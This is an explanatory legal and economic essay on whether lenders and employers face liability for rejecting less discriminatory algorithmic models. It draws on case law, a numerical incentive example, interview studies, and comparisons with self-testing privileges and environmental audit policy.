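Developers build the original model to score as well as possible on a chosen measure, so a fairer one will often score slightly worse on it. Relman Colfax, the monitor, was right to warn that a firm that requires a fairer model to match the original's score will rarely adopt one, and that its search could become "window-dressing". The monitor conceded that a court might still side with Upstart, and no court has decided the matter.

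Little in this record suggests bad faith. Upstart gave the monitor unusual access to its data, gave a reason consistent with how it treats other models, and adopted nearly all of the monitor's other recommendations, including the 0.90 threshold. It also developed its own method for finding fairer models, but planned to use it mainly when the ratio fell below 0.80, because of the operating cost. Upstart says its approach can substantially reduce disparities, but the monitor did not verify this. A plaintiff could still argue that Upstart set the wrong standard and win a disparate impact case without proving bad motive.

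### Models that won't last or can't explain themselves

A lender might reject B because it expects B to deteriorate faster than A. This is a good reason if the lender tested both models on data from a later period, or from a region it plans to enter, and B did worse. It isn't enough to have tested only B, or to cite a general worry that conditions may change, since that applies to A too. Relman Colfax would hold an alternative to the checks the lender already applies to its other models, such as whether performance is similar across several test samples. That seems the right standard, because a lender that invents a new check for the fairer model has probably already decided to reject it.

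Explainability matters especially in lending, because the Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles refused applicants to specific reasons. If the lender cannot work out why B refused someone, it may not be able to use B lawfully. A lender making this objection could support it by trying to produce those reasons for a sample of applicants under both models. The objection has some force when A is a simple formula and B is a large neural network, but almost none against an alternative like Model 2, which was the same kind of model as Upstart's and used only facts that Upstart already used.

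B might also be worse for another group. The monitor would not have recommended a model that created a significant new disparity for a group or became noticeably less accurate for one, but it did allow small changes. In its example, a model raises the approval ratio for Black applicants from 0.68 to 0.88 and lowers the ratio for women from 0.99 to 0.98. A firm should normally accept that trade-off. A lender that rejected B to protect women should therefore have figures showing that B would have had more than a trivial effect on them.

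### Could adopting model B be discrimination?

The most unusual reason for rejecting B is that choosing it might be illegal. The argument relies mainly on *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). New Haven gave firefighters a promotion exam, and few Black candidates scored high enough to be promoted. Fearing a disparate impact suit, the city threw out the results. White and Hispanic firefighters who would have been promoted sued for disparate treatment and won. The Supreme Court held that an employer may not take such a race-based step to avoid disparate impact liability unless it has a "strong basis in evidence" that it would otherwise be liable. Besides the disparity, the city needed strong evidence that the exam was not job-related or that it had refused an equally valid, less discriminatory alternative, and it had strong evidence of neither.

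Two years later, the Second Circuit explained in *United States v. Brennan* that a strong basis requires more than speculation or a fear of being sued, but less than the proof needed to win a disparate impact case.

King and Wang think this leaves employers in a paradoxical position. An employer has to adopt a less discriminatory alternative that a worker proposes and proves, but it may fear a "reverse discrimination" suit for adopting the same alternative if it finds it by itself. They say this fear has made well-meaning employers reluctant to change, though they support the claim with legal analysis rather than a survey of employers. They found no case in which a worker had won on the basis of a less discriminatory alternative. Both are lawyers at Littler Mendelson, and King also co-wrote the 2019 article by Scherer and colleagues.

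King and Wang's conclusion is more favourable to model B than this suggests. They propose building a hiring model so that women make up at least as large a share of the past employees it picks out as they do of the existing workforce. This constraint applies only during development, and does not fix how many women the model will select from future applicants. King and Wang argue that this avoids the problem in *Ricci*, because the employer changes nobody's result and no applicant has yet relied on the old method. They would still want strong evidence that the new model is a less discriminatory alternative, which brings back the problem of how close its accuracy must be.

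Black and colleagues reach a similar result with a simpler argument. They argue that a firm that chooses between equally effective models before using either has not treated anyone differently because of race, so it does not need the *Ricci* defence. The New Haven firefighters had studied for and passed an examination, then lost their promotions, whereas nobody has a comparable claim to be judged by model A before the lender has adopted it. The Court said in *Ricci* that Title VII allows an employer to consider, before giving a test, how to design it so that people of every race have a fair opportunity.

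A refused applicant from group 1 could answer that the lender had two equally accurate models and chose B for its racial results. That sounds like acting "because of" an effect on a group, in *Feeney*'s words. This is the best argument on the other side, and *Ricci* does not fully rebut it, since wanting a fair opportunity for everyone is different from wanting a particular ratio. The answer probably depends on how the lender made B. If it retrained the model or dropped a marginal input, B scores every applicant on the same neutral facts. If B takes race as an input or uses a lower passing score for one group, its decisions are based on race, and the lender has an excellent reason to reject it. Black and colleagues accept that some newer techniques fall into a grey area between these cases.

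The timing of the switch also matters. A lender that has already scored this month's applicants with A, dislikes the result and rescores them with B is acting much more like New Haven than one that starts using B next month.

### The risk since 2025

Adopting a fairer model has become riskier, mostly because of changes in federal policy. In *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), the Supreme Court held unanimously that a member of a majority group suing under Title VII does not have to meet a higher standard than anyone else. The ruling removed an obstacle to reverse discrimination suits in several parts of the country, but did not change what counts as discrimination. The following month, the Attorney General warned recipients of federal money that even neutral criteria are unlawful if an organisation designs them to favour or disfavour people by race or another protected trait.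 HUD expressed a similar worry in its 2026 notice.

Courts have been more tolerant of neutral changes. In *Coalition for TJ v. Fairfax County School Board* (2023), the Fourth Circuit upheld a selective public school's decision to replace its entrance exam with race-neutral criteria, even though the board wanted a more diverse intake. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2024. Because this was a constitutional case about a school, a private lender can take only indirect reassurance from it.

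The federal retreat from disparate impact could also narrow the "strong basis in evidence" defence in *Ricci*, which an employer can use only if it faced a real prospect of disparate impact liability. If courts adopt the Justice Department's narrow view of that liability, fewer employers will face that prospect, and fewer will be able to use the defence. The same would apply to a car lender if courts agree with the CFPB that the credit statute does not cover disparate impact. This matters only to firms whose choice counts as race-based. A lender that picks the fairer of two neutral models before using either should not normally need the defence, but its lawyers can no longer tell it that the federal government agrees.

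### Rejecting a model on legal advice

If the lender rejected B on its lawyers' advice, that advice would not by itself defeat a disparate impact claim, because such a claim does not depend on the lender's motives. The lender might try to rely on another passage in *Ricci*, where the Court said that New Haven could defend itself against a later suit by Black firefighters by pointing to its strong basis in evidence that throwing out the results would have been disparate treatment. The lender could similarly argue that it rejected B to avoid breaking the law. But when Michael Briscoe, a Black firefighter, sued New Haven, the Second Circuit allowed his claim to go ahead in 2011 and declined to turn that passage into a general defence. The lender would also need strong evidence that adopting B would have been illegal, which would be hard to find for a neutral model that it had not yet used.

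The advice could help the lender considerably on the separate question of whether it acted in bad faith. A firm that sincerely believes a model is illegal does not show hostility to anyone by refusing to use it. The belief is more credible if the lawyers gave the advice before the decision, knew both models' results and addressed how the developers had built B. If B used a separate passing score for each group, the advice was plainly sound. If B only left out one input, a court might expect the lawyers to explain why that was a problem, and their explanation would be more plausible in 2026 than in 2021.

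General advice to "stay away from race" would be a much weaker reason for rejecting B. Once the lender has seen both reports, it knows the racial results of choosing either model, so keeping A does not make the decision race-blind. A careful lender would ask its lawyers whether a different version of B would avoid the problem, and one that never asked may have wanted a reason to reject B.

The lender also has to decide whether to reveal the legal advice, because a party that relies on such advice to prove good faith generally gives up privilege on that subject. The applicant could then read what the lender told its lawyers about B, including any other reasons for rejecting it.

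## Would penalties for rejected models make firms stop searching?

If courts or regulators penalise firms for rejecting less discriminatory models, some firms may decide not to look for any, because a lender that never builds such a model has no test report to hand over and no rejection to explain. Whether a firm does so depends on the cost of searching, the cost of adopting what it finds, and the legal risk of not searching.

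### An illustrative example

This example assumes a firm that cares only about money, with illustrative figures in millions of dollars. A search costs 0.1 and finds a viable alternative 80% of the time. Adopting the alternative costs either 0.1 or 2.0, with equal probability, and the firm learns which only after the search. A cheap alternative might be a new version of the same model, while an expensive one might need new data and software. Losing a lawsuit costs 10. The firm has a 5% chance of losing one if it never searched, and 1% if it searched and either adopted the alternative or found nothing.

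Suppose that rejecting an alternative carries the same 5% risk as never searching, so that it costs 0.5 on average. Counting the remaining 1% risk, adoption costs 0.2 in the cheap case and 2.1 in the expensive one. The firm will adopt a cheap alternative and reject an expensive one, and the average cost of searching is

0.1 + (0.2 × 0.1) + (0.4 × 0.2) + (0.4 × 0.5) = 0.40.

The four terms are the cost of the search itself, the legal risk if it finds nothing, the cost of adopting a cheap alternative, and the cost of rejecting an expensive one. Not searching costs more, at 0.50, so the firm searches.

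If a penalty raises the risk after a rejection to 30%, rejecting an alternative costs 3.0. That is more than adopting even the expensive one, so a firm that searched would adopt whatever it found. The last term becomes 0.4 × 2.1, and the average cost of searching rises to 1.04. Not searching still costs 0.50, so the firm does not search. Applicants lose the 40% chance that the firm would have found and willingly adopted the cheap alternative.

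A duty to search can reverse this by making firms liable for not searching. If a firm that never searched has a 20% chance of losing, not searching has an expected cost of 2.0, so the firm searches again and adopts whatever it finds.

| | No extra penalty | Penalty for rejecting | Penalty and duty to search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk after rejecting an alternative | 5% | 30% | 30% |
| Risk after not searching | 5% | 5% | 20% |
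| Average cost of searching | 0.40 | 1.04 | 1.04 |
| Average cost of not searching | 0.50 | 0.50 | 2.00 |
| What the firm does | Searches, and adopts only a cheap alternative | Does not search | Searches, and adopts any alternative |
| Chance that it adopts a fairer model | 40% | 0% | 80% |

### When a penalty backfires

The penalty does not have to be severe to deter the firm. On these numbers, it stops searching once rejecting a model carries more than a 7.5% risk, compared with 5% for never having searched.

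The result depends on the firm not knowing in advance what adoption would cost. If it did know, the penalty would not discourage any search it would otherwise have made. If it knew that any alternative would be cheap to adopt, searching would cost 0.28 on average, and the firm would search under all three rules because it would never need to reject anything. If it knew that any alternative would be expensive, searching would cost 0.52 even without the penalty, and the firm would not search.

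The example also assumes that a court treats both kinds of rejection alike. A court that accepted the firm's reasons for rejecting the expensive alternative might leave that risk at 5%, and apply the 30% only to a firm that rejected the cheap one. The average cost of searching would then fall back to 0.40, and the firm would never face the 30% risk, because it would adopt the cheap alternative anyway. So the firm is deterred by the prospect of a penalty for a rejection it can justify, and it will search less if it doubts that courts will recognise a good reason.

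Shavell (1992), in *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk*, studied a more general version of this problem. He showed that strict liability, under which people pay for the harm they cause however careful they were, can lead them to learn the right amount about a risk and take the right precautions. They gain nothing by staying ignorant, because what they owe does not depend on what they knew. The rule without an extra penalty is similar in one respect, since the firm that deploys A faces the same risk whether or not it has heard of B.

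A duty to search keeps the firm searching, but it may also force the firm to adopt models that cost more than they are worth. Suppose the fairer model is worth 1.0 to the applicants it would help. Leaving aside the cost of lawsuits, the rule without an extra penalty produces an average net gain of 0.26, because the firm adopts only the cheap alternative. The penalty alone produces a net gain of zero. The penalty combined with the duty produces a net loss of 0.14, because 40% of the time the firm spends 2.0 to provide a benefit of 1.0. If the fairer model were worth more than 2.0 to applicants, the combination would be the best of the three. Discrimination law does not usually assign a value to equal opportunity in this way, although courts do consider cost when deciding whether an alternative is viable.

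The penalty for rejection, rather than the duty to search, causes the forced adoptions. If the firm faced a 20% risk for never searching and still faced a 5% risk for rejecting an alternative, it would search and adopt only the cheap alternative. Once the risk for not searching exceeds 10.4%, the firm will search however harsh the penalty for rejection, because it can always avoid that penalty by adopting what it finds.

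### How cheap is ignorance?

Employers have faced very little legal risk from claims that they passed over a less discriminatory alternative. King and Wang found forty to fifty employment cases in which workers tried to prove that such an alternative existed, and the workers failed every time. In *Gillespie v. Wisconsin* (1985), for example, applicants for state personnel jobs suggested replacing a written test with a multiple-choice or commercial one. The Seventh Circuit rejected the suggestion because the applicants offered no data to support it.

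Employers may still face some risk despite these defeats. If workers had a 6% or 7% chance of winning each such case, they would lose forty to fifty in a row about one time in twenty. Court decisions also leave out settlements, and an employer can lose at an earlier step without anyone proving an alternative. But a typical employer's chance of losing on this ground may well be lower than the 5% in the example, because most employers never face such a case.

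A report on a rejected model would supply the data that the applicants in *Gillespie* lacked, so rejecting a model is already riskier for a firm than never searching. Nobody has measured the difference in risk, but with the example's numbers, a difference of only two and a half percentage points would make the firm stop searching.

Courts have sometimes given employers credit for searching, which gives firms a reason to search. In *Clady*, the case about Los Angeles firefighters, the Ninth Circuit called the county's search for alternatives "extensive". The county had surveyed the examinations used by more than a hundred counties and cities. King and Wang also cite *Erdman v. City of Madison* (2022), where a federal court held that a fire department had met its obligation to investigate alternatives. These decisions support the assumption that a firm lowers its risk by searching and finding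 nothing, though neither case involved an employer that had found a suitable alternative and rejected it.

Firms would gain less by not searching if plaintiffs could reliably search for less discriminatory models themselves. Gillis, Meursault and Ustun, in *Less Discriminatory Alternatives*, describe a method that searches systematically through simple models that add up weighted facts about an applicant. An outside auditor would need to know the accuracy and disparity of the lender's model, but not need the model itself or its training data.

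### What a search and an adoption cost

Black and colleagues think that a search adds little work to ordinary model development, but concede that a successful search might sometimes cost more than a developer is willing or able to bear. Some in the industry object that the search has no natural end. Hays and colleagues quote a complaint on a financial services blog that regulators had proposed "no constraints or limits on this search".

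This complaint has some mathematical support. Laufer and colleagues prove that deciding whether any less discriminatory model exists is NP-complete, so no known method can do it quickly in every case. But they show that a firm with full information about its applicants could efficiently get very close to the smallest possible disparity. A firm that did so would have little to fear from a rule that counted only significant improvements, though real firms have only samples.

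Hays and colleagues offer a way to decide when to stop searching. A firm puts a value on each unit of reduction in disparity, and stops when the expected reduction from one more model is worth no more than the cost of training it. For example, if a model costs $500 to train and the firm values a one-point reduction at $50,000, it should stop when another model would reduce disparity by an average of 0.01 points or less. The firm does not know the true expected reduction, so the method calculates an upper limit that holds with high probability, and the firm can show that limit to a court. On public credit and housing data, each new model reduced disparity by only hundredths of a percent after about 60 models, and in several cases the gains were tiny after fewer than ten.

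On that evidence, a simple search by retraining could cost much less than the $100,000 in the example. But the firm sets *b* itself, and a firm that puts a low value on reducing disparity can justify stopping almost immediately. The method also assumes that every candidate model meets the firm's business needs, and it leaves out legal risk and the cost of adoption. It can therefore help a firm decide how long to search, but not whether to start.

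The cost of adopting a less discriminatory model includes the risk of a reverse discrimination suit. In the example without an extra penalty, if losing such a suit also cost the firm 10, a 2.5% chance of losing one after adopting the cheap alternative would be enough to stop the firm from searching. *Affirmative Algorithms* (2020) argues that uncertainty over what the law allows has made government agencies and technologists reluctant even to assess bias. Removing penalties for rejected models would not help a firm that fears being sued for adopting a less discriminatory one.

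There appears to be no published formal model of how a firm decides whether to search when discrimination law may penalise it for what it finds. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) considers the related question of when organisations should have to disclose how their decision systems work. It argues that disclosure lets outsiders check compliance, helps them identify discriminatory practices, and can encourage organisations to reduce errors. These benefits come from disclosing a system that already exists, but a firm that expects to have to disclose its rejected models can avoid building them.

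### What lenders say they do

The best evidence about real firms comes from *The Fair Lending Model*, which draws on interviews with 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside vendors in the US financial industry. Every participant who worked at a lender covered by fair lending law described a team responsible for complying with it. Almost all of them believed regulators expected them to test their models, and many said their firms looked for less discriminatory models when a test showed a disparate impact.

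Participants said they searched mainly because of examinations, in which regulators inspect a lender's practices whether or not anyone has complained. One lawyer said "we go through fair lending exams all the time", and that the search was more about avoiding an unpleasant examination than the risk of a lawsuit. Several participants thought the work would not happen at all without regulators.

This fits the example reasonably well. Lenders have good reason to search when an examiner expects it, even if private plaintiffs almost never win. Lenders also prepared memos for examiners that recorded any viable alternatives they had found and why they had not adopted them. They kept searching even though a plaintiff would want these memos. So a record of rejected models does not always stop firms from searching, at least when a regulator expects the search and the penalty for rejection is modest.

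Participants described the opposite in fields with less supervision. One who worked with insurers saw no regular testing for bias, and a lawyer said that testing the law doesn't require could add to a firm's legal risk. But lenders and insurers differ in many ways besides supervision, so the comparison is only suggestive.

The study has other limits. The researchers recruited partly through their own professional networks and interviewed nobody from smaller financial institutions. Participants may have described their employers too favourably. Four of the six authors had previously argued for a duty to search. The interviews do not show how often lenders found or rejected a viable alternative.

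Since the interviews, federal pressure to search has largely disappeared. Gillis and colleagues describe a CFPB report for 2023 that told lenders to have a process for considering "a range of less discriminatory models". The CFPB later announced that it would stop assessing bias on statistical evidence alone, and then removed disparate impact from its credit rule. If examinations were the main motive, lenders should now be searching less, especially where state regulators are inactive. No published study seems to have tested this. Examination findings would help, but fair lending supervision is confidential.

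### Employers and technology companies

There appears to be no comparable study of how employers search for less discriminatory models, or of whether fear of liability has led any to stop. The closest evidence is indirect and comes from interviews with people who work on algorithmic fairness.

*What We Can't Measure, We Can't Understand* (2020) reports that participants feared legal liability if their organisations uncovered discrimination without a clear plan to fix it. One described a "balancing test" in which lawyers weighed the benefits of testing for bias against the risk that the results would leak or come out in a lawsuit. Participants said it was often easier not to collect demographic data at all. Not collecting the data is the most complete way to avoid searching, because a firm that does not know its applicants' race or sex cannot measure any model's disparities.

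A regulator can make that excuse harder to use. In a 2014 paper, the CFPB described how it estimated race from people's surnames and addresses, and many lenders took this as permission to use the same method in their own tests. But *The Fair Lending Model* notes that being able to rely on estimates gave lenders a reason to avoid asking borrowers for their race, and so to keep using less accurate data.

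### Searches that are unlikely to find anything

A firm can run a weak search instead of a proper one or none at all. Most participants in *The Fair Lending Model* described "drop-one" analysis as their main method. The lender removes one fact about applicants, such as the age of their oldest account, retrains the model, and checks whether the disparity has fallen. It then puts that fact back and removes the next. Several participants said this no longer works for complex models. One likely reason is that such a model can often reconstruct the missing information from other facts.

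Lenders also have an innocent reason to search narrowly. Many fear that using demographic data to build a model would count as disparate treatment, so they avoid more effective methods. One lender let its developers estimate a model's bias during development but limited how many times they could do so, in case they used the results to work out applicants' race by trial and error. An outsider would find it hard to distinguish a search limited by such caution from one designed to fail.

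A strict performance tolerance has much the same effect. A former regulator told the researchers that several companies allowed no loss of performance. Such a company may test many models with smaller disparities, but it rarely has to record rejecting a viable one, because almost none qualify. Another lender often did not test models that used ordinary credit data, because it was confident it could defend them as standard practice.

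In the example, a token search would be the firm's cheapest option under all three rules. If it costs 0.02, finds nothing, and carries the same 1% risk as a proper search, its total cost is 0.12. A proper search becomes the better choice only if courts recognise token searches often enough to raise their risk above 3.8% with no extra penalty for rejection, or above 10.2% with a 30% penalty and a duty to search. A harsher penalty therefore makes it more important that courts can recognise a token search, because the firm has more to gain by faking a proper one.

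### Keeping the results out of court

A firm can also search properly but keep no record of what it rejects. A developer might compare A and B on a screen, choose A and save nothing. If nobody can prove that the firm knew of B, rejecting it carries the same 5% risk as never searching, and the average cost of searching is 0.40 even with a 30% penalty. The firm still searches and adopts cheap alternatives, but it keeps worse records because of the penalty.

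*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) describes the same incentive in safety-critical industries. Without a duty to document risks and let outsiders examine the documents, developers have a reason to suppress written evidence of danger, such as an engineer's email warning of a design fault. With such a duty, developers can come to want the record, because it shows they took care. A duty to search for less discriminatory models would work similarly, since a lender with no records could not prove that it had searched.

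Deletion is more dangerous when it is selective. A firm that keeps the proof of its search but deletes the report on B appears to have found nothing. In the example, this would reduce the firm's average cost under the penalty and the duty from 1.04 to 0.20, and the firm would reject even the cheap alternative. The law forbids such deletion once the firm expects a lawsuit, but often not before. A log of every model tested would make missing reports easier to notice, but only if the firm could not rewrite it.

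Some firms have lawyers direct the testing so they can claim privilege over the results. Suppose a firm could disclose a search that found nothing or led to an adoption, and conceal one that led to a rejection. Its average cost would again be 0.40, because a concealed rejection would look like no search at all. Courts limit selective disclosure, but a firm may still hope to benefit from it. A firm that can test in private may find and adopt a fairer model it would otherwise never have built, but applicants lose the evidence, and the people who build the models may never see the results.

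*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a study of insurance for AI, reports that something like this has happened after cyberattacks. Insurers and their customers sometimes turn to lawyers before safety engineers, and investigators' findings are kept secret so that they cannot become evidence of negligence, which prevents other companies from learning from them. This does not show how often firms use privilege to hide rejected models, and hiding them leaves little evidence for researchers to count.

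### Leaving the search to a vendor

An employer that buys its screening software can leave the search to the vendor. This may work well if vendors compete to offer fairer models. A vendor with a hundred customers can spread the $100,000 cost of a search across them, at $1,000 each. *Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (2019) argues that vendors have a reason to build demonstrably unbiased tools, because the employers who buy them are legally responsible for hiring decisions.

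However, every vendor in its sample that made concrete claims about reducing bias referred to the four-fifths rule. Under this rule of thumb, each group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the highest group's rate. Model A fails this test and model B passes. A vendor that aims only to pass has no reason to look for a model better than B, or to look at all if its original model reaches 80%. The paper warns that a vendor might put its customers in legal jeopardy if it could reduce disparity further without losing accuracy and did not.

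*The Fair Lending Model* points out that fair lending law covers lenders but not the vendors of credit scores. A lender that buys a score can search for alternatives to its own model but usually cannot retrain the score. In its final report on Upstart, Relman Colfax recommended that federal examiners also review how outside developers test their models. Without such a review, the vendor may know about the rejected model while the lender has the legal duty, and the applicant may have no way to learn that the model exists.

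## How has the law treated other firms that examined themselves and found problems?

Like the lender that tested model B, a factory that audits its own emissions or a car maker that tests a safer fuel tank may create the best evidence against itself. Some rules keep a firm's findings out of court or reduce its fines, usually on condition that it corrects the problems it found. But in product safety and patent law, a firm that knew of a problem may have to pay much more than one that did not.

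### The self-test privilege in lending

In 1996 Congress created a privilege for lenders that test themselves for discrimination. Under the CFPB's *§ 1002.15 Incentives for self-testing and self-correction*, neither an agency nor an applicant can obtain or use the results of a qualifying test in a case under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. HUD's *Scope of privilege* (1997) gives mortgage lenders the same protection under the Fair Housing Act. The Federal Reserve Board, which wrote the original credit rule, said that differences in how the two rules are organised were not meant to have a substantive effect. The privilege has its own statute, *Incentives for self-testing and self-correction* in the U.S. Code, so it does not depend on the effects test that the CFPB removed in April 2026. HUD's version was still in place in February 2026.

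To qualify, a test must be voluntary, and the lender must design and use it specifically to check its compliance with credit discrimination law. It must also produce facts that nobody could derive from the lender's loan or application files. The standard example is sending fictitious applicants to the lender's branches to see how staff treat them.

The comparison of models A and B would probably fail the last requirement. The lender ran both models on records of past applicants, and the official commentary says that "a statistical analysis of data derived from existing loan files is not privileged". The lender could reply that B's predictions did not exist until it built B. That argument fits the privilege's purpose, which is to encourage lenders to produce new information, but not its wording, because B's predictions came from existing files. The privilege also covers only the part of a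 test that checks compliance, and the lender made the comparison to choose a model for ordinary business. If the CFPB's current view is correct and the Act does not recognise disparate impact, a search for a model with less of it arguably does not test compliance with the Act.

A lender might have a stronger claim to privilege if it collected new facts. Regulation B allows it to ask applicants their race and sex for a qualifying self-test, so the answers, and some analysis of them, might be privileged. But the predictions would still come from the old files, and it is unclear how a court would treat a test that combined the two.

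When a qualifying test shows that a violation is more likely than not, the results stay privileged only if the lender acts on them. It must identify the policy that probably caused the violation, assess how far the violation extends and take steps to remedy it, such as changing the policy or offering loans to people it wrongly refused. A test that finds no violation is privileged without any correction, but the lender's own view that nothing needs correcting is not final, because a judge may read the documents in private to check. The lender that kept A would therefore have to argue that A was probably lawful, which is the question the applicant wants the report on B to help answer.

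A lender loses the privilege over its test results if it voluntarily discloses any part of them to an applicant, an agency or the public, or if it uses them to defend itself. It therefore cannot show a court how carefully it searched while withholding what it found. It must also disclose that it ran a test, along with the test's method and scope. Once a court finds a violation or the lender admits one, the applicant can use the results to argue about the penalty or remedy.

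The privilege does not apply in lawsuits brought only under state fair lending law, where lenders may now face the most legal risk. It also excludes tests that the government requires. When HUD proposed its version in the Federal Register, it said that tests directed by a federal or state regulator would not qualify. If the law required lenders to search for less discriminatory models, the privilege would therefore not cover those searches.

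No published study appears to have measured whether the privilege leads lenders to test more. The privilege probably does not cover comparing candidate models, so it is unlikely to have done much to encourage searches for fairer ones. Employers have no equivalent privilege under Title VII.

### Privileges that do not require correction

Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications between a firm and its lawyers made to get legal advice, whether or not the firm corrects anything. In *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), the Supreme Court applied it to employees' answers in a company's internal investigation of suspected bribes. The Court added that the privilege protects communications, not the underlying facts. An applicant might therefore be unable to obtain an engineer's memo to the lender's lawyers about B, but could question the engineer under oath about which models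 the lender tested and what it found.

A separate rule protects work product, which is material that a party prepares because it expects a lawsuit. A report that the lender would have produced anyway to choose a model is unlikely to qualify for either protection.

Some courts have also recognised a privilege for "self-critical analysis". In *Bredice v. Doctors Hospital* (1970), a federal court in Washington kept the records of a hospital's staff reviews out of a malpractice case, reasoning that doctors would not criticise each other's work frankly if patients could read the minutes. Later courts were mostly unconvinced and, according to FindLaw, have rarely applied the privilege to compliance audits. In *University of Pennsylvania v. EEOC* (1990), the Supreme Court refused to create a similar privilege for confidential peer reviews in a tenure dispute.

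In *Dowling v. American Hawaiian Cruises* (1992), the Ninth Circuit also refused to shield routine pre-accident safety reviews from plaintiffs. It thought companies would keep doing such reviews anyway, because preventing accidents prevents lawsuits. That reasoning applies well to tests of a model's accuracy, which every lender needs, but less well to tests of disparity, because a developer can skip those and still build a model that predicts default.

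### Environmental audits

Environmental law has the most evidence on what happens when regulators reward self-examination. The issue became prominent after the Coors Brewing Company investigated its plant in Golden, Colorado, and found that spilled beer was producing illegal ethanol emissions. Coors reported the problem, and the state sought more than $1 million in fines. *Environmental Self-Auditing* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2000) uses the case to introduce a model of why ordinary fines discourage firms from looking for problems.

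In their model, a firm cannot fix a problem until it has investigated, but investigating makes the regulator more likely to catch the firm, for instance by creating documents. Suppose a problem does $100,000 of harm and, as in their numerical example, the regulator catches 30% of firms that have investigated and 15% of those that have not. The fine must be $333,333 to make a firm that has investigated weigh the full harm when it decides whether to fix the problem, since 30% of that is $100,000. But a firm that never investigated then expects to pay only $50,000. If the repair costs $60,000, the firm is better off not knowing, even though the repair would prevent $100,000 of harm.

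Pfaff and Sanchirico's basic solution is to fine firms more if they did not investigate. With a fine of $666,667, these firms also pay $100,000 on average, so avoiding an investigation no longer saves them money. By contrast, ordinary strict liability works in Shavell's model, where investigating does not raise the chance of getting caught.

A regulator often cannot tell whether a firm investigated, so the article suggests looking for signs, such as how the regulator found the violation. In its example, 70% of the investigating firms that get caught are caught through a revealing document, compared with 20% of the others. The regulator can therefore set a lower fine when it finds such a document. The expected fine equals the harm for both kinds of firm if the fine is 1⅓ times the harm when there is a revealing document and eight times the harm when there is not. (The article prints 1⅓ as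 one-third, but the sums work only with 1⅓.) On this logic, finding the report on B in a lender's files would be a reason to fine the lender less.

They call another version "inverse negligence", in which the regulator adds a fine if it finds a harm that the firm would have fixed had it known. This reverses the usual practice in criminal enforcement, where a firm is punished more severely if it knew about the problem. A lender would face the extra fine if it never searched for a less discriminatory model and a search would have found one it would willingly have adopted.

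The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) adopted a more cautious policy in 1995. Under the revised version, *Incentives for Self-Policing* (2000), the EPA waives the punitive part of a civil penalty for a firm that meets nine conditions. The conditions include finding the violation through an audit or a compliance system, disclosing it within 21 days, correcting it and preventing a recurrence. A firm that finds the violation in some other way but meets the remaining conditions gets a 75% reduction in the punitive part. Repeat violations and those that cause serious harm do not qualify, and the EPA can still recover whatever the firm gained by breaking the law. The EPA does not routinely request audit reports, although it may seek information if it has independent evidence of a violation.

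The approach still has official support. In a 2025 memo, the EPA's acting head of enforcement told staff to promote voluntary audits and self-reporting so that companies "find and fix" problems (Pritzlaff, 2025, *Reinforcing a “Compliance First” Orientation for Compliance Assurance and Civil Enforcement Activities*).

More than 20 states went further in the 1990s. Some made audit reports privileged, some gave immunity from fines to firms that disclosed and corrected violations, and many did both. The EPA opposed these laws, and firms can lose their protection in federal court. According to Adams and Reese's *Scope of Privilege for Environmental Compliance Audits*, a federal judge in Texas refused in 2021 to apply the state's privilege in a Clean Air Act case against Woodville Pellets.

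### Did protection make firms look?

The National Conference of State Legislatures surveyed environmental managers at 988 manufacturing sites. Two EPA officials, Stoner and Miller (1999), reported the results in *National Conference of State Legislatures Study Finds That State Environmental Audit Laws*.

| | States with a privilege or immunity law | States with an audit policy only | States with neither |
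|---|---|---|---|
| Sites that audited four years earlier | 74% | 76% | 73% |
| Sites that audited at the time of the survey | 78% | 82% | 80% |
| Auditing sites that had ever disclosed a violation they found | 28% | 29% | 29% |

Auditing grew everywhere, but no more in the states that protected it than in the others. The prospect of an inspection did seem to matter. Respondents at 90% of the sites said a very important reason to audit was to find and correct violations before inspectors found them. When the EPA's Midwest office offered 22 small steel mills reduced penalties for disclosing violations, and warned that it would inspect mills the following year, 12 of them disclosed violations.

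The survey has limits. The EPA paid for it, although it did not design or run it, and only 41% of the sites responded. All were manufacturers with major environmental permits, and such sites may audit regardless of the law. The managers also reported only whether they audited, but not how thoroughly.

Data on pollution are more favourable to privilege. In *Statutory Rewards to Environmental Self-Auditing* (2008), Guerrero and Innes compared toxic emissions from 93 industries across the states from 1989 to 2003. They estimated that privilege laws reduced emissions by 8% to 16%, depending on the statistical model, while complete immunity raised them by about 5% to 12%. They suggest that both protections encourage audits, but that complete immunity also weakens a firm's reason to prevent violations. They did not observe the audits, and states that passed these laws may have differed in other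 ways that affected pollution.

Firms that used the EPA's policy mostly disclosed minor problems. Pfaff, Sanchirico and colleagues (2002), in *Big Field, Small Potatoes*, found that 91.5% of the violations they disclosed concerned reporting or record-keeping, compared with 17% in the EPA's ordinary cases. The average proposed penalty, before any reduction, was $5,674, compared with $17,800 in ordinary cases that the EPA decided internally. Some of this gap exists because the policy excludes serious harm. But the gap also suggests that firms were not disclosing their worst findings to the EPA. They may have fixed serious problems quietly, or avoided looking for them.

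Disclosure may still be a sign that a firm is improving. *Coming Clean...and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2007) found that regulators inspected sites less after they disclosed violations, and that those sites later complied better with the Clean Air Act. The published study, *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2011), also reports better environmental performance. It is hard to know how much of the improvement the policy caused, because firms that volunteer may already have decided to do better. *Do Environmental Audits Improve Long-term Compliance* (Evans, Liu and Stafford, 2011) tried to correct for this kind of self-selection among Michigan manufacturers and found that auditing had no significant long-run effect on compliance. Sites with poor records were also less likely to audit.

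The evidence that protection increases auditing is therefore weak, and the evidence that inspections do is somewhat better. This agrees with what lenders told interviewers about examinations. The comparison with environmental audits fits best when a lender tests A, finds an unjustified disparity and replaces A with B. It fits badly when the lender keeps A, because the EPA's policy requires correction and, as Guerrero and Innes note, states typically withdraw the privilege from a firm that does not diligently correct a violation. A leaking pipe is also already a violation when the firm finds it, whereas finding B does not by itself establish that A is unlawful, so the lender may honestly believe that it has nothing to correct.

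### Safer designs that car makers rejected

Product cases resemble the dispute over model B more closely. In many states, a person injured by a badly designed product must show that the manufacturer could have used a reasonable alternative design, much as an applicant must show a less discriminatory alternative. The manufacturer's own files are often the best place to find such a design.

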